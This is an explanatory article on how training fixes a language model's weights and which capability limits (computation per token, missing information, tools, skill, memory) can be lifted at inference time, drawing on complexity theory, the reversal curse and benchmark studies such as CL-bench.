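# Training-Time and Inference-Time Limits on AI Capability

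## What training fixes and what can still change in use

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. Later rounds of training teach it to answer questions and carry out tasks. The weights usually stay fixed when people use the finished model. Running the model to get output is called inference.

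A model's performance can vary with how it is used, even when its weights are frozen. The same model may fail a problem when it has to answer immediately but solve it when it can write out its working, look something up or try twenty times. Other failures persist whatever the user tries, and only more training removes them.

### One request, from prompt to answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, contains a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. The answer is a coffee bean. Suppose a user types the riddle into a chatbot.

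Software first splits the text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives detailed figures for GPT-3, an OpenAI model now long superseded. Its tokens average about 0.7 of a word. They pass through 96 layers, each of which combines the numbers that represent the text with its own share of the model's 175 billion weights and passes the result on. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling rule uses these probabilities to pick a token, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. The software adds the token to the text and starts the next pass.

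Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, condense the pass into one line:

o = g_θ(x₀, x₁, …, x_m)

Here the x's are the input tokens, θ is the weights, and o is the output. Training sets θ, which stays fixed in ordinary use. Three things can still change: the input tokens, the number of times the function runs, and what other software does with the output.

A model's context is the set of tokens it takes as input, including the user's prompt, any standing instructions from the operator, any documents, and the model's own output so far. GPT-3's context could hold 2,048 tokens. Since the output returns to the context, a model can write down intermediate steps and then use them. This chain of thought gives it extra forward passes before it answers. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report*, a system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and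 defended the answer line by line, while a reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Developers train reasoning models to write useful chains, so the two answers may differ because of different weights as well as different amounts of writing.

Ordinary software surrounds the model. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, calls this software scaffolding, though many researchers call it a harness. The site defines it as code built around a language model to augment its capabilities, excluding anything that changes the model's internals, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data). A scaffold could let the model search the web for the riddle or save the answer for next week.

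### Training process, trained model, deployed system

The claim "Language models need enormous amounts of data" is about a training process, which consists of the data, algorithm and computing power that produce the weights. "GPT-3 cannot reverse a word" is about a trained model. "The assistant forgets what I told it last week" is about a deployed system, which consists of the model and its context, computing time, tools and any memory.

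The distinction between an AI model and an AI system matters in law. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, treats models as essential components of AI systems but not as systems on their own. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that existing definitions leave this distinction ambiguous. They propose defining the model as only the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. This excludes the prompt, the operator's standing instructions, the temperature setting and any database the system searches, but includes a small trained add-on to a frozen model, because the add-on consists of trained parameters. Under this definition, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system because it combines several models with a chat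 interface and web access.

A claim about the training process does not carry over to the model it produces. GPT-3, the classic example, was trained on 300 billion tokens, far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, and Brown and colleagues listed this poor sample efficiency among its limitations. Yet the trained model could improve at a task from just a few examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues tested this with word puzzles that were unlikely to occur in the training data. In one, a random punctuation mark or space separated the letters of a word, and GPT-3 had to restore the word. It solved 8% of these puzzles with only an instruction, 45% with one solved example, and 67% with a hundred, with no change to its weights. On words whose letters had been rotated, the score rose from 4% to 22% to 38%.

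Pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, needs hundreds of billions of tokens, but it gave GPT-3's weights the ability to improve at a task after one example. The improvement lasts only while the examples are in the context, so the next user starts again at 8% accuracy. Examples did not help with every task. On words spelled backwards, GPT-3 stayed below 1% however many it got. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model was learning a new task from the prompt or recognising one it had already met, though they thought real learning was most likely on the artificial puzzles.

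Inferring a system's capability from its model's is just as unsafe. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the same model scores differently in different scaffolds. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The scores of six leading models in the standardised scaffold spanned only 4.9 points.

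Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put a number on the problem for agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps with tools. They used 22 benchmarks and a reliability coefficient:

reliability = variance from lasting differences ÷ (variance from lasting differences + variance from noise)

A coefficient of 1 means a ranking would stay the same in a fresh test. The coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold. For the models inside those systems, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark. Even an unlimited number of test problems would raise the coefficient for models by at most about 0.10, because much of the remaining noise comes from having tried so few scaffolds.

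Not every test finds that scaffolds have a large effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports on three models, each run in three scaffolds on the same 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. Because variance is a squared quantity, 0.3% is compatible with a standard deviation of up to nearly three percentage points between scaffolds, which is still well short of the 9.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5. The scaffold did affect token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold (2.6 million) as in another (1.3 million). The size of a scaffold's effect seems to depend on the models, tasks and scaffolds, so an assessor has to measure it.

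Improvement in use also differs from further training. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate methods that change a system's state while it is running from methods that only use more computation on the current task. They use "state" broadly to include stored memories, prompts and, in some research systems, the weights. They count improvement through a separate offline process as training, as when a company collects conversations and fine-tunes the model on them a month later.

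### Six limits and what to try against each

Any of six limits may cause a deployed model to fail. The table lists them in a sensible order for an assessor to check, starting with the easiest.

| Limit | Example of a failure | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computation per token | A wrong answer to a long sum, given at once with no working | Let the model write a chain of thought first |
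| Missing information | A wrong answer about an event later than the training data | Put the facts into the context |
| Unreliable success | A correct proof in one attempt out of twenty | Make several attempts and check them |
| Lack of tools | Code with a bug that a single test run would expose | Connect the tool through a scaffold |
| Missing skill | Wrong answers in an unfamiliar notation, even with the rules supplied | Give worked examples; if they fail, fine-tune |
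| Inability to keep learning | A correction on Monday, the same mistake on Tuesday | Store notes in a memory; if they fail, update the weights |

The first two remedies need only a different request or a changed setting. Repeated attempts multiply the computing bill and help little unless a person or program can recognise the right answer, and tools take engineering work. Missing skill comes late in the list because its strongest remedy is more training, and because the limits above it are easily mistaken for it. A model that lacks one fact, or room to write out its working, gives wrong answers that look like incompetence. Inability to keep learning comes last because it shows only over several sessions.

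### What counts as lifting a limit

A remedy has lifted a limit if it improves results on new problems of the same kind and the assessor can say what caused the improvement.

The problems have to be new because a model can otherwise repeat answers from its training data. GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right when its prompt included examples. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 test sums and found only 17, so memorised sums could account for very little of the score. Worked examples can also leak answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding about τ-bench, a test built on customer-service conversations, that the official scaffold that supplies worked examples includes some that overlap with the test. A better score with that scaffold might show only that the model was given the answers.

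Identifying the source of a gain requires changing one thing at a time. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports such comparisons for coding agents. With the scaffold held fixed, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the later Opus 4 raised the share of solved tasks from 49.0% to 73.2%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet held fixed, the share ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Comparing only the lowest and highest of these four figures would show a gain of almost 40 points, but not how much of it came from better weights.

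Chance may also explain a change in score, particularly in small tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a trial in which changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks. The noise from running each task only once was 0.133, or two tasks. The paper presents the result as an estimate and does not claim statistical significance.

Even a well-established gain may apply to only one model. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, compared four models in two scaffolds and found that neither scaffold was consistently better. One model, Seed2.1 Pro, did better with OpenAI's Codex in biology and chemistry but with Claude Code in physics. A remedy that worked for last year's model, or for a competitor's, is worth testing but may not work for the current one.

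### "Cannot", "rarely does" and "was not asked well"

A wrong answer can have three explanations. The model may be unable to solve such problems however it is used. It may solve them occasionally and have failed this time. Or it may solve them regularly when the request makes clear what the user wants.

GPT-3's results on the LAMBADA test show how a poorly framed request can lower a model's score. The test presents a passage without its final word and asks for that word. Nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word should follow, so a language model that simply continues the text spreads its probability over longer continuations that are also good English. GPT-3 scored 76% in this form. Brown and colleagues then recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions and put several solved ones in front. GPT-3 scored 86% with the same weights on the same test, because the examples showed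 what kind of answer to give. With only one example it scored 72.5%, lower than with none, and an assessor who stopped there would have concluded that examples do harm.

It is harder to tell whether a model cannot do a task or only rarely does it. Brown and colleagues wrote that none of their models could restore words spelled backwards, yet GPT-3, with examples in the prompt, got 0.44% of the 10,000 test words right, or about 44. These may have been lucky guesses at common words, or the model may have had a weak form of the skill that many attempts per word would have brought out. One score per word cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference hardly mattered in practice in 2020, but it matters much more when the task is dangerous and the user can make ten thousand attempts.

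Some failures do not come from the model. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against drawing a diagnosis from one failed item, because the cause may be chance in sampling, an ambiguous question or a grader that processed the answer incorrectly. It recommends looking for a stable pattern across groups of similar problems. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 runs, 13 trials failed because two of the scaffolds supplied a different version of a software component from the one the grader used. The agent rebuilt part of the program with the scaffold's version, and the grader crashed.

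The claim that a model "cannot" do a task is the hardest verdict to justify, because it rules out success under every prompt and every inference budget, including those nobody has tried. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as separate open problems how to prove that a model lacks a capability without testing it on every possible input, and how to tell a missing capability from one that the test failed to elicit. An assessor can instead make a weaker but exact claim, that the model failed on specific problems, with specific prompts and tools, at a given length of reasoning and in a given number of attempts.

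## Limits on computation per token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that applies a fixed number of layers to each token. GPT-3 uses the same 96 layers to answer "Is 7 odd?" and to produce the last digit of a long product.

Each layer of the network processes every position in the text at once. At each position, an operation called attention collects information from earlier positions, and the layer then processes that information. One layer can therefore make thousands of comparisons in parallel, but their results reach other positions only in the next layer. A calculation in which each step needs the previous step's result uses up layers, and it may need more layers than the network has.

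### Eight swaps, in one pass and on paper

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps the objects in positions 1 and 2, then those in positions 2 and 5, 3 and 5, 1 and 3, 4 and 5, 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and finally 3 and 4. Which object is now first?

A model that has to answer in one pass can save layers by merging neighbouring swaps in parallel. Write 25341 for the rearrangement that puts the object from position 2 first, the object from position 5 second, and so on. The first round merges the eight swaps into four rearrangements, the second merges those into two, and the third leaves one:

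- Round 1: 25341, 52143, 15324, 52431
- Round 2: 15243, 45231
- Round 3: 43521

The last code turns ABCDE into DCEBA, so D is first. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps. Sixteen swaps need four rounds, and a thousand need ten. But the number of layers stays the same, so the method fails on a long enough list.

A model that may write before it answers can do what most people would do on paper, and write down the row after each swap:

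ABCDE → BACDE → BECDA → BEADC → AEBDC → AEBCD → ACBED → DCBEA → DCEBA

Each row requires only one small change to the previous row, and the eighth change is no harder than the first. The list can be as long as the context allows.

### Why one pass falls within TC0

Perhaps a cleverer method than merging pairs could handle lists of every length with a fixed number of layers. Complexity theorists study such questions with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is its longest path from input to output, and so the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Two classes of problems matter here:

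- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however long the input. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), and a gate can take any number of inputs.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Each gate takes at most two inputs.

In both classes the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length, for instance as its square or cube. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Complexity theorists widely believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it. NC1 is in turn contained in P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The August 2026 survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta) lists even whether TC0 equals P as an open question.

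Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer's forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. They assumed that the network's numbers have about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens, just enough to number the positions in the text. Under that assumption, a constant-depth circuit can do the arithmetic of one layer, and because the number of layers is fixed, the circuit for the whole forward pass also has constant depth.

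The swap problem is in NC1, because merging the swaps in pairs takes logarithmic depth. It is also as hard as any problem in NC1. For this result, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) relies on Barrington's 1986 theorem that very shallow circuits can translate any NC1 problem into a question about a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Each rearrangement can be written as at most four swaps, so the result holds for swaps alone. If a transformer could solve the swap problem in one pass for lists of every length, TC0 would therefore equal NC1.

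Real models have less precision than the theorem allows, since they use a fixed 16 or 32 bits regardless of the text's length. Li and colleagues proved that fixed precision lowers the upper bound on what a model can compute to AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. No AC0 circuit can tell whether a long string contains an even number of 1s.

All these bounds apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and the required length may be very large. Even if swaps filled all 2,048 tokens of GPT-3's context, merging pairs would take only 11 rounds, and GPT-3 has far more layers than that. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their results do not rule out a practical transformer solving hard problems on short inputs. So if a large model gets thirty swaps wrong when it answers immediately, the more likely explanation is that it didn't learn the merging method in training.

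### What written steps add

Each time a model writes a token, the next forward pass can use all its layers to build on that result. How much this adds to what the model can compute depends on how the chain of thought's length grows with the input length n.

For an input of n tokens, a chain of thought of log n tokens, or about ten for an input of a thousand, adds almost nothing. Li and colleagues explain that if each token is one of two symbols, a chain of T tokens has 2^T possible contents, which is only about n when T is log n. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one, so any problem solved with such a chain was already in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) used somewhat different assumptions in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* and obtained a slightly higher ceiling, the problems that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory.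 They could not name a concrete reasoning problem for which such a short chain would help.

A linear chain, with about one written step per input token, clearly extends what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with such a chain can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input symbol by symbol and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For the swap problem, the machine needs 120 states, one for each possible order of the five objects, and the chain records the state after each swap. A transformer with a linear chain still cannot solve problems that need much more than quadratic time.

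With a polynomial chain, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. One such problem is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, for which about n² steps are enough. Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a different construction. Each written token holds the output of one gate, so T tokens can reproduce any circuit of T gates, though the construction can use different weights for each input length. A polynomial chain requires a polynomial number of forward passes, which Merrill and Sabharwal expect to be impractical for a large model in many cases.

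Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the five-object problem. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, about the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. With written steps, even shallow networks did well. Written steps also supply more information during training, which might have explained the improvement. To test this, they trained other networks to predict the same intermediate states without feeding those states back in as input. These networks had the extra information but not the extra computation, and they failed on the five-object problem.

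The written tokens have to carry the intermediate results. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model wrote dots before its answer, as many as the problem seemed to need, and did no better than when it answered directly. Dots give the model more passes, but they carry no intermediate results for the next pass to build on.

Some experimental models run the same layers repeatedly, which adds sequential steps without writing more tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that these looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. Counting a looped model's written tokens would therefore underestimate the computation behind its answer.

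### Being able to express a procedure and having learned it

The theorems about written steps prove that suitable weights exist but, as Merrill and Sabharwal caution, not that training will find them. A trained model may therefore fail at a problem that some set of weights could solve. Impossibility results apply to every trained model, because if no weights can solve a problem, no training method will produce a model that solves it.

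*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested seven theories of what a transformer can do in one pass against the performance of large language models and of small transformers trained on one task each. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. Weights that solve a task can exist without training ever reaching them. For example, the parity task, which asks whether a string contains an even number of 1s, belongs to TC0, so the TC0 theory counts it as easy, but the small transformers could not fit even their training data.

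A correct prediction of failure may rest on the wrong reason. Several of the theories class parity as hard because, under their assumptions, no weights can solve it. But the failure on the training data suggested to Altabaa and colleagues that the optimisation had got stuck. An assessor who blames depth for every failure on a step-by-step problem would make the same mistake.

A procedure learned on short problems may not work on longer ones. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied when chains of thought are guaranteed to keep working beyond the lengths seen in training. Assuming an idealised model of learning, a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings, they found that only problems in TC0 have chains of thought guaranteed to work on all longer inputs. Requiring this guarantee therefore removes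 the extra computational power that chain of thought provides.

The difficulty comes from two operations, copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest of several entries about the same thing. Kraus and colleagues handled the first by giving each item its own marker, and the second by recording changes ("from 1 to 0") instead of only new values. With unlimited markers, the guarantee extends to every computable function. A real model has a finite vocabulary, but a finite set of markers would be enough because its context is also finite.

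They then trained six-layer transformers on problems of up to 30 items and tested them on up to 60. On parity, the standard written format failed at the longer lengths, but the format that recorded changes worked up to twice the training length. On the five-object problem, the method worked with markers up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved it further. All the models had the same architecture and were allowed to write out their steps, but they had learned to write those steps in different forms.

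### Can a prompt make a model compute anything?

*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single transformer with fixed weights can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. Because the proof only establishes that one such transformer exists, it does not show that prompting can overcome every limit set in training.

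Qiu and colleagues chose the transformer's weights by hand, rather than by training, so that it executes programs for a simple imaginary computer with two memory tapes. The prompt is such a program, written in an alphabet of 23 tokens, and the chain of thought is a log of its execution. A computation of t steps needs a chain of about t log t tokens. A fixed network can therefore serve as a general-purpose computer that is programmed through its prompt.

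The theorem predicts very little about a deployed model. Training on text may not produce weights that execute programs without error. The user would also have to know the program already, so the theorem doesn't help someone who hopes the model will supply the method. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a chain of unlimited length. Qiu and colleagues show that limited precision is enough for any given computation, but the number of bits required increases with the length of the input and the computation.

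The conclusion reverses if precision stays fixed instead of growing. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single fixed-precision transformer cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought, because the signals that mark positions eventually repeat and small attention weights round to zero. Exact arithmetic inside the network would not fully solve this, because the influence of one changed token on the output shrinks almost in proportion to the length of the text. Changing one digit may therefore barely affect the output even when it completely changes the correct answer. The paper also proves that an agent with an external memory and simple tools is Turing-complete.

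### Testing for the limit

The practical test uses one model and one set of problems, and varies only how much the model can reason. In the first condition, the model answers immediately, with any hidden reasoning switched off. In the second, it reasons freely. In the third, it reasons within a series of token budgets, say 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000. The problems should vary in size, and answers cut off by the budget should be counted separately from wrong ones.

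| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at once, right with reasoning | Too little computation per token | Allow reasoning in use; expect the failure to return wherever a product disables it |
| Right either way | Few dependent steps, or a memorised answer | Try larger, newly made problems |
| Wrong at every budget, even on small problems | Missing information or skill | Supply the facts, then worked examples |
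| Right on small problems, wrong on large ones at every budget | Errors that accumulate, or a method that does not extend | Change the format of the steps, or add a tool |
| Better with more tokens, then level | Computation is no longer what holds the model back | Examine the remaining errors one by one |
| Better with more tokens, then worse | Long chains introduce errors of their own | Cap the budget near the peak |

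*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) gives a clear example of the first row. Each of its 3,000 puzzles listed 3 to 16 on–off variables and a series of trials, and the model had to identify which two variables determined the outcome under a given logical rule. When DeepSeek V3 had to answer directly, its accuracy dropped almost immediately towards chance or zero as variables were added. With written reasoning, the same model did far better, although it still made errors on larger puzzles whose rule was "exactly one of the two" or its opposite, which are harder because a single trial eliminates few candidates. DeepSeek R1, which had extra training in reasoning, remained nearly perfect throughout, but it also has different weights, so only the comparison within V3 isolates the effect of written steps.

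The form of the reasoning can matter as much as its presence. Kraus and colleagues gave the five-object problem and a logic problem to three open models with between 7 and 70 billion weights, with five worked examples in each prompt. Adding numbered markers to the examples generally raised accuracy, especially on longer problems. Without markers, the models sometimes did worse than random guessing on long problems because they stopped following the instructions. In another test, the models had to state the final values of variables in code without any reasoning. They did much better when comments in the code recorded each change of value, because they did not have to compute the intermediate results themselves.

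Reasoning also does not make accuracy independent of problem size. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, an older set of small and medium-sized reasoning models, on four simple tasks with up to 500 items. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the number of items n:

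p(n) = p_∞ + (p₀ − p_∞) · e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the success rate for the smallest problems, p_∞ is the floor it approaches for very large ones, and ν measures how many items the model can handle before accuracy drops off. For adding a list of numbers, ν was about 26 for the model with 1.5 billion weights and 364 for the one with 70 billion. Accuracy would decline exponentially if the model had the same small chance of going wrong at every item. If this is the cause, the largest model made a mistake that ruined its answer about once in 364 numbers. Doubling the number of weights multiplied ν by only about 1.6, and larger models did not need systematically fewer tokens for a correct answer.

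Laber and colleagues cite several studies of mathematics and logic problems in which accuracy fell as chains of reasoning became longer, or rose to a peak and then fell. Researchers call stopping short of the peak "underthinking" and going past it "overthinking". They still disagree about whether extra tokens help more in one long chain or in several separate attempts.

Such curves are easy to misread because models write longer chains for harder problems. Both Hu and colleagues and Laber and colleagues found that output grew with the size of the problem. If an assessor sorts a model's answers by length, the long ones will include more hard problems, and so more errors, even if every additional token helped. Neither team set token budgets, so their results do not show whether a larger budget would have corrected the wrong answers. Testing that requires running the same problems at each budget.

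## When the missing thing is information

Written reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. No chain of thought will produce a train fare from a table the model has never read. Putting the table into the context fixes this, and also tests whether missing information was the problem. An assessor asks the same questions with and without the table, keeping the model, wording and reasoning budget fixed.

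The run without the document is the control. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions about a product manual correctly when it has the manual. If it gets 55% without the manual, most of its score comes from training or guessing, and the test provides little evidence of its ability to use a document. If it gets 2% without the manual, nearly all of its score comes from having the manual.

Sometimes the information was never in the training data, as when a model trained only on old text is asked about later events. In other cases the weights hold a fact, but the model cannot produce it when asked about it in an unusual way.

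### Facts that come out in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Thirty of the facts appeared in 30 paraphrases each, always with the description before the name. The model then produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts it had learned with the name first, its accuracy was 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse.

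The model did not seem to have learned the reversed fact even weakly, since it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Models with 350 million and 175 billion weights both failed, as did a small model trained on 40,000 documents instead of 3,600. But the largest GPT-3 reversed every fact when Berglund and colleagues put the statement in the prompt, after three worked examples, instead of relying on what the model had learned in training.

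Berglund and colleagues' tentative explanation is that training on "A is B" adjusts the weights so that A makes B more likely, but doesn't reward the model for predicting A from B.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's mother or father in 79% of cases. They then asked it to name the child of each parent it had identified, and it succeeded in only 33% of cases, even though it had ten attempts at each question and needed only one correct answer. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiment with invented people because the researchers did not know what GPT-4's training text contained.

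Changes to training can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, with names left intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions.

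Facts in the weights can also be hard to combine. In the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) describes an experiment on birth years. GPT-4 could recall when many famous people were born, but when it had to say immediately which of two people was born first, it did barely better than chance if their birth years fell within a ten-year range. A chain of thought should help here, because the model can write down both years and then compare them. It would help less with a reversed fact, because the model would have to come up with Tom Cruise's name before it could recall who his mother is.

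### The same material in the context and in the weights

In Berglund and colleagues' prompt test, GPT-3 had the relevant statement in its prompt, while the fine-tuned model had to retrieve it from everything it had learned. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to make a fairer comparison. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or left its weights alone and put the same documents in its context. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to the right answer and to several wrong ones.

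The model with the documents in context scored close to 100% on reversed questions about the invented celebrities. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four names, because it chose names it had learned to produce during fine-tuning, whatever the question. The original model without the documents scored near chance, so it had not already learned the facts elsewhere.

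The advantage of the context varied across the other tests:

- For 100 comparisons between made-up things ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), it was smaller. Unfamiliar words may be part of the reason, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered the in-context score.
- For 69 syllogisms, fine-tuning gave better than chance results, but the context gave much better ones.
- For 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories, the context was moderately better. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the same conclusions. Both methods struggled with categories about which the articles stated a single fact.

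A long context also had drawbacks. With the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues supplied only about an eighth of the documents because more text interfered with the model's answers. On some tests, including the syllogisms, a smaller version of the model did worse with the documents in context than after fine-tuning.

Lampinen and colleagues then improved the fine-tuning data by having a language model read the documents and write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, which they added to the training set. Fine-tuning now did about as well as putting the documents in the context for the celebrities, and better in many cases for the invented categories. The added text only stated what the original documents already implied, in the form that later questions required. A user can get around a reversal failure by supplying the fact, and a developer can remove it by using more computation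 on the training data, so the failure is not a fixed limit of the network.

### A benchmark of unfamiliar documents

A reversed fact requires only one sentence, but a new employee with a company handbook has to apply dozens of provisions at once, including some that nobody mentions when assigning the work. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to test whether models can do this. The benchmark has 1,899 tasks across 500 contexts. Experts created the contexts by inventing material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altering existing material, or choosing knowledge too new or obscure for models to have learned well. Inputs average 10,400 tokens and can reach 65,000.

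Another model grades each answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, 16.6 per task on average. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. In a check of 100 graded answers, human annotators found the grader accurate more than 90% of the time.

The documents were necessary but far from sufficient for solving the tasks. Without them, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of 1,000 sampled tasks. With them, it solved 23.7% of all tasks, the best result among the ten models that Dou and colleagues tested. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, DeepSeek V3.2 13.2%, and the average was 17.2%.

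Newer models have made modest progress. As of 24 May 2026, the Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.4 first with 27.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro eighth with 20.8%. Models released since then may do better. GPT-5.4 also had the best score, 19.3%, in *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses group chats, personal notes and activity logs instead of professional documents. In the group chats, models often confused who had said what.

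Too little computation explains only a small part of these failures. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its CL-bench score from 21.2% to 23.7%. Dou and colleagues classified the errors in the failed answers, some of which had more than one. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant material in 55.3% of its failures, misapplied it in 61.5%, and broke a formatting instruction in 35.3%. Better models tended to ignore less of the context, but every model misapplied it in at least 60% of its failures.

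### Why one reading misses the rules

The all-or-nothing score makes models look worse than their answers might suggest. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1, at medium reasoning effort, met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. The figures only partly support the paper's description of most failures as near misses. Only 281 tasks, about a fifth of the failures, fell short by a single criterion, and the average failed answer missed more than a third of its criteria.

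In 75.3% of the near misses, the missed criterion concerned a local rule about how to answer rather than a fact. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a model receives a 40,000-token context and a short request to log anomalies in a stream of events. A rule somewhere in the context requires the log to include an exact warning label whenever an event number is missing. A model that finds and reports the missing number still fails if it leaves out the label.

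The request gives no hint of that rule. Zhong and colleagues estimate that a reader could infer only 23.3% of such rules from the user's question, though 95.5% can be traced to the context. This may be why none of the twelve methods they tried for retrieving, reorganising or checking material beat the plain prompt by more than one percentage point. A search for passages related to the question tends to find the facts needed for the answer but miss the rules that govern it.

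Zhong and colleagues therefore had the model list the context's requirements, draft an answer, check it against the list and repair it. In *Compile, Don't Memorize*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) converted the context into a structured list of rules and wrote small programs to check answers against some of them. In *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model set practice tasks on the document while another tried to solve them, and turned the failures into notes for later use. The table gives the share of CL-bench tasks solved.

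| Method | Model | Plain prompt | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of requirements, then draft, check and repair | GPT-5.1 | 22.6% | 28.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1% | 22.3% |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 14.1% | 19.4% |
| Structured rules and checking programs | Kimi K2.5 | 15.4% | 21.4% |
| | GLM-5 | 16.1% | 21.2% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| | Qwen3-Next-80B | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| Notes from practice tasks | GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 25.8% |
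| | GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 16.5% |

The methods use more computation than a plain prompt, but the right list of rules mattered more to the gains than the extra computation. When Zhong and colleagues spent the same computation on general criticism of the draft, the score returned to the baseline, and when they gave the model a list from a different task, the score fell below it.

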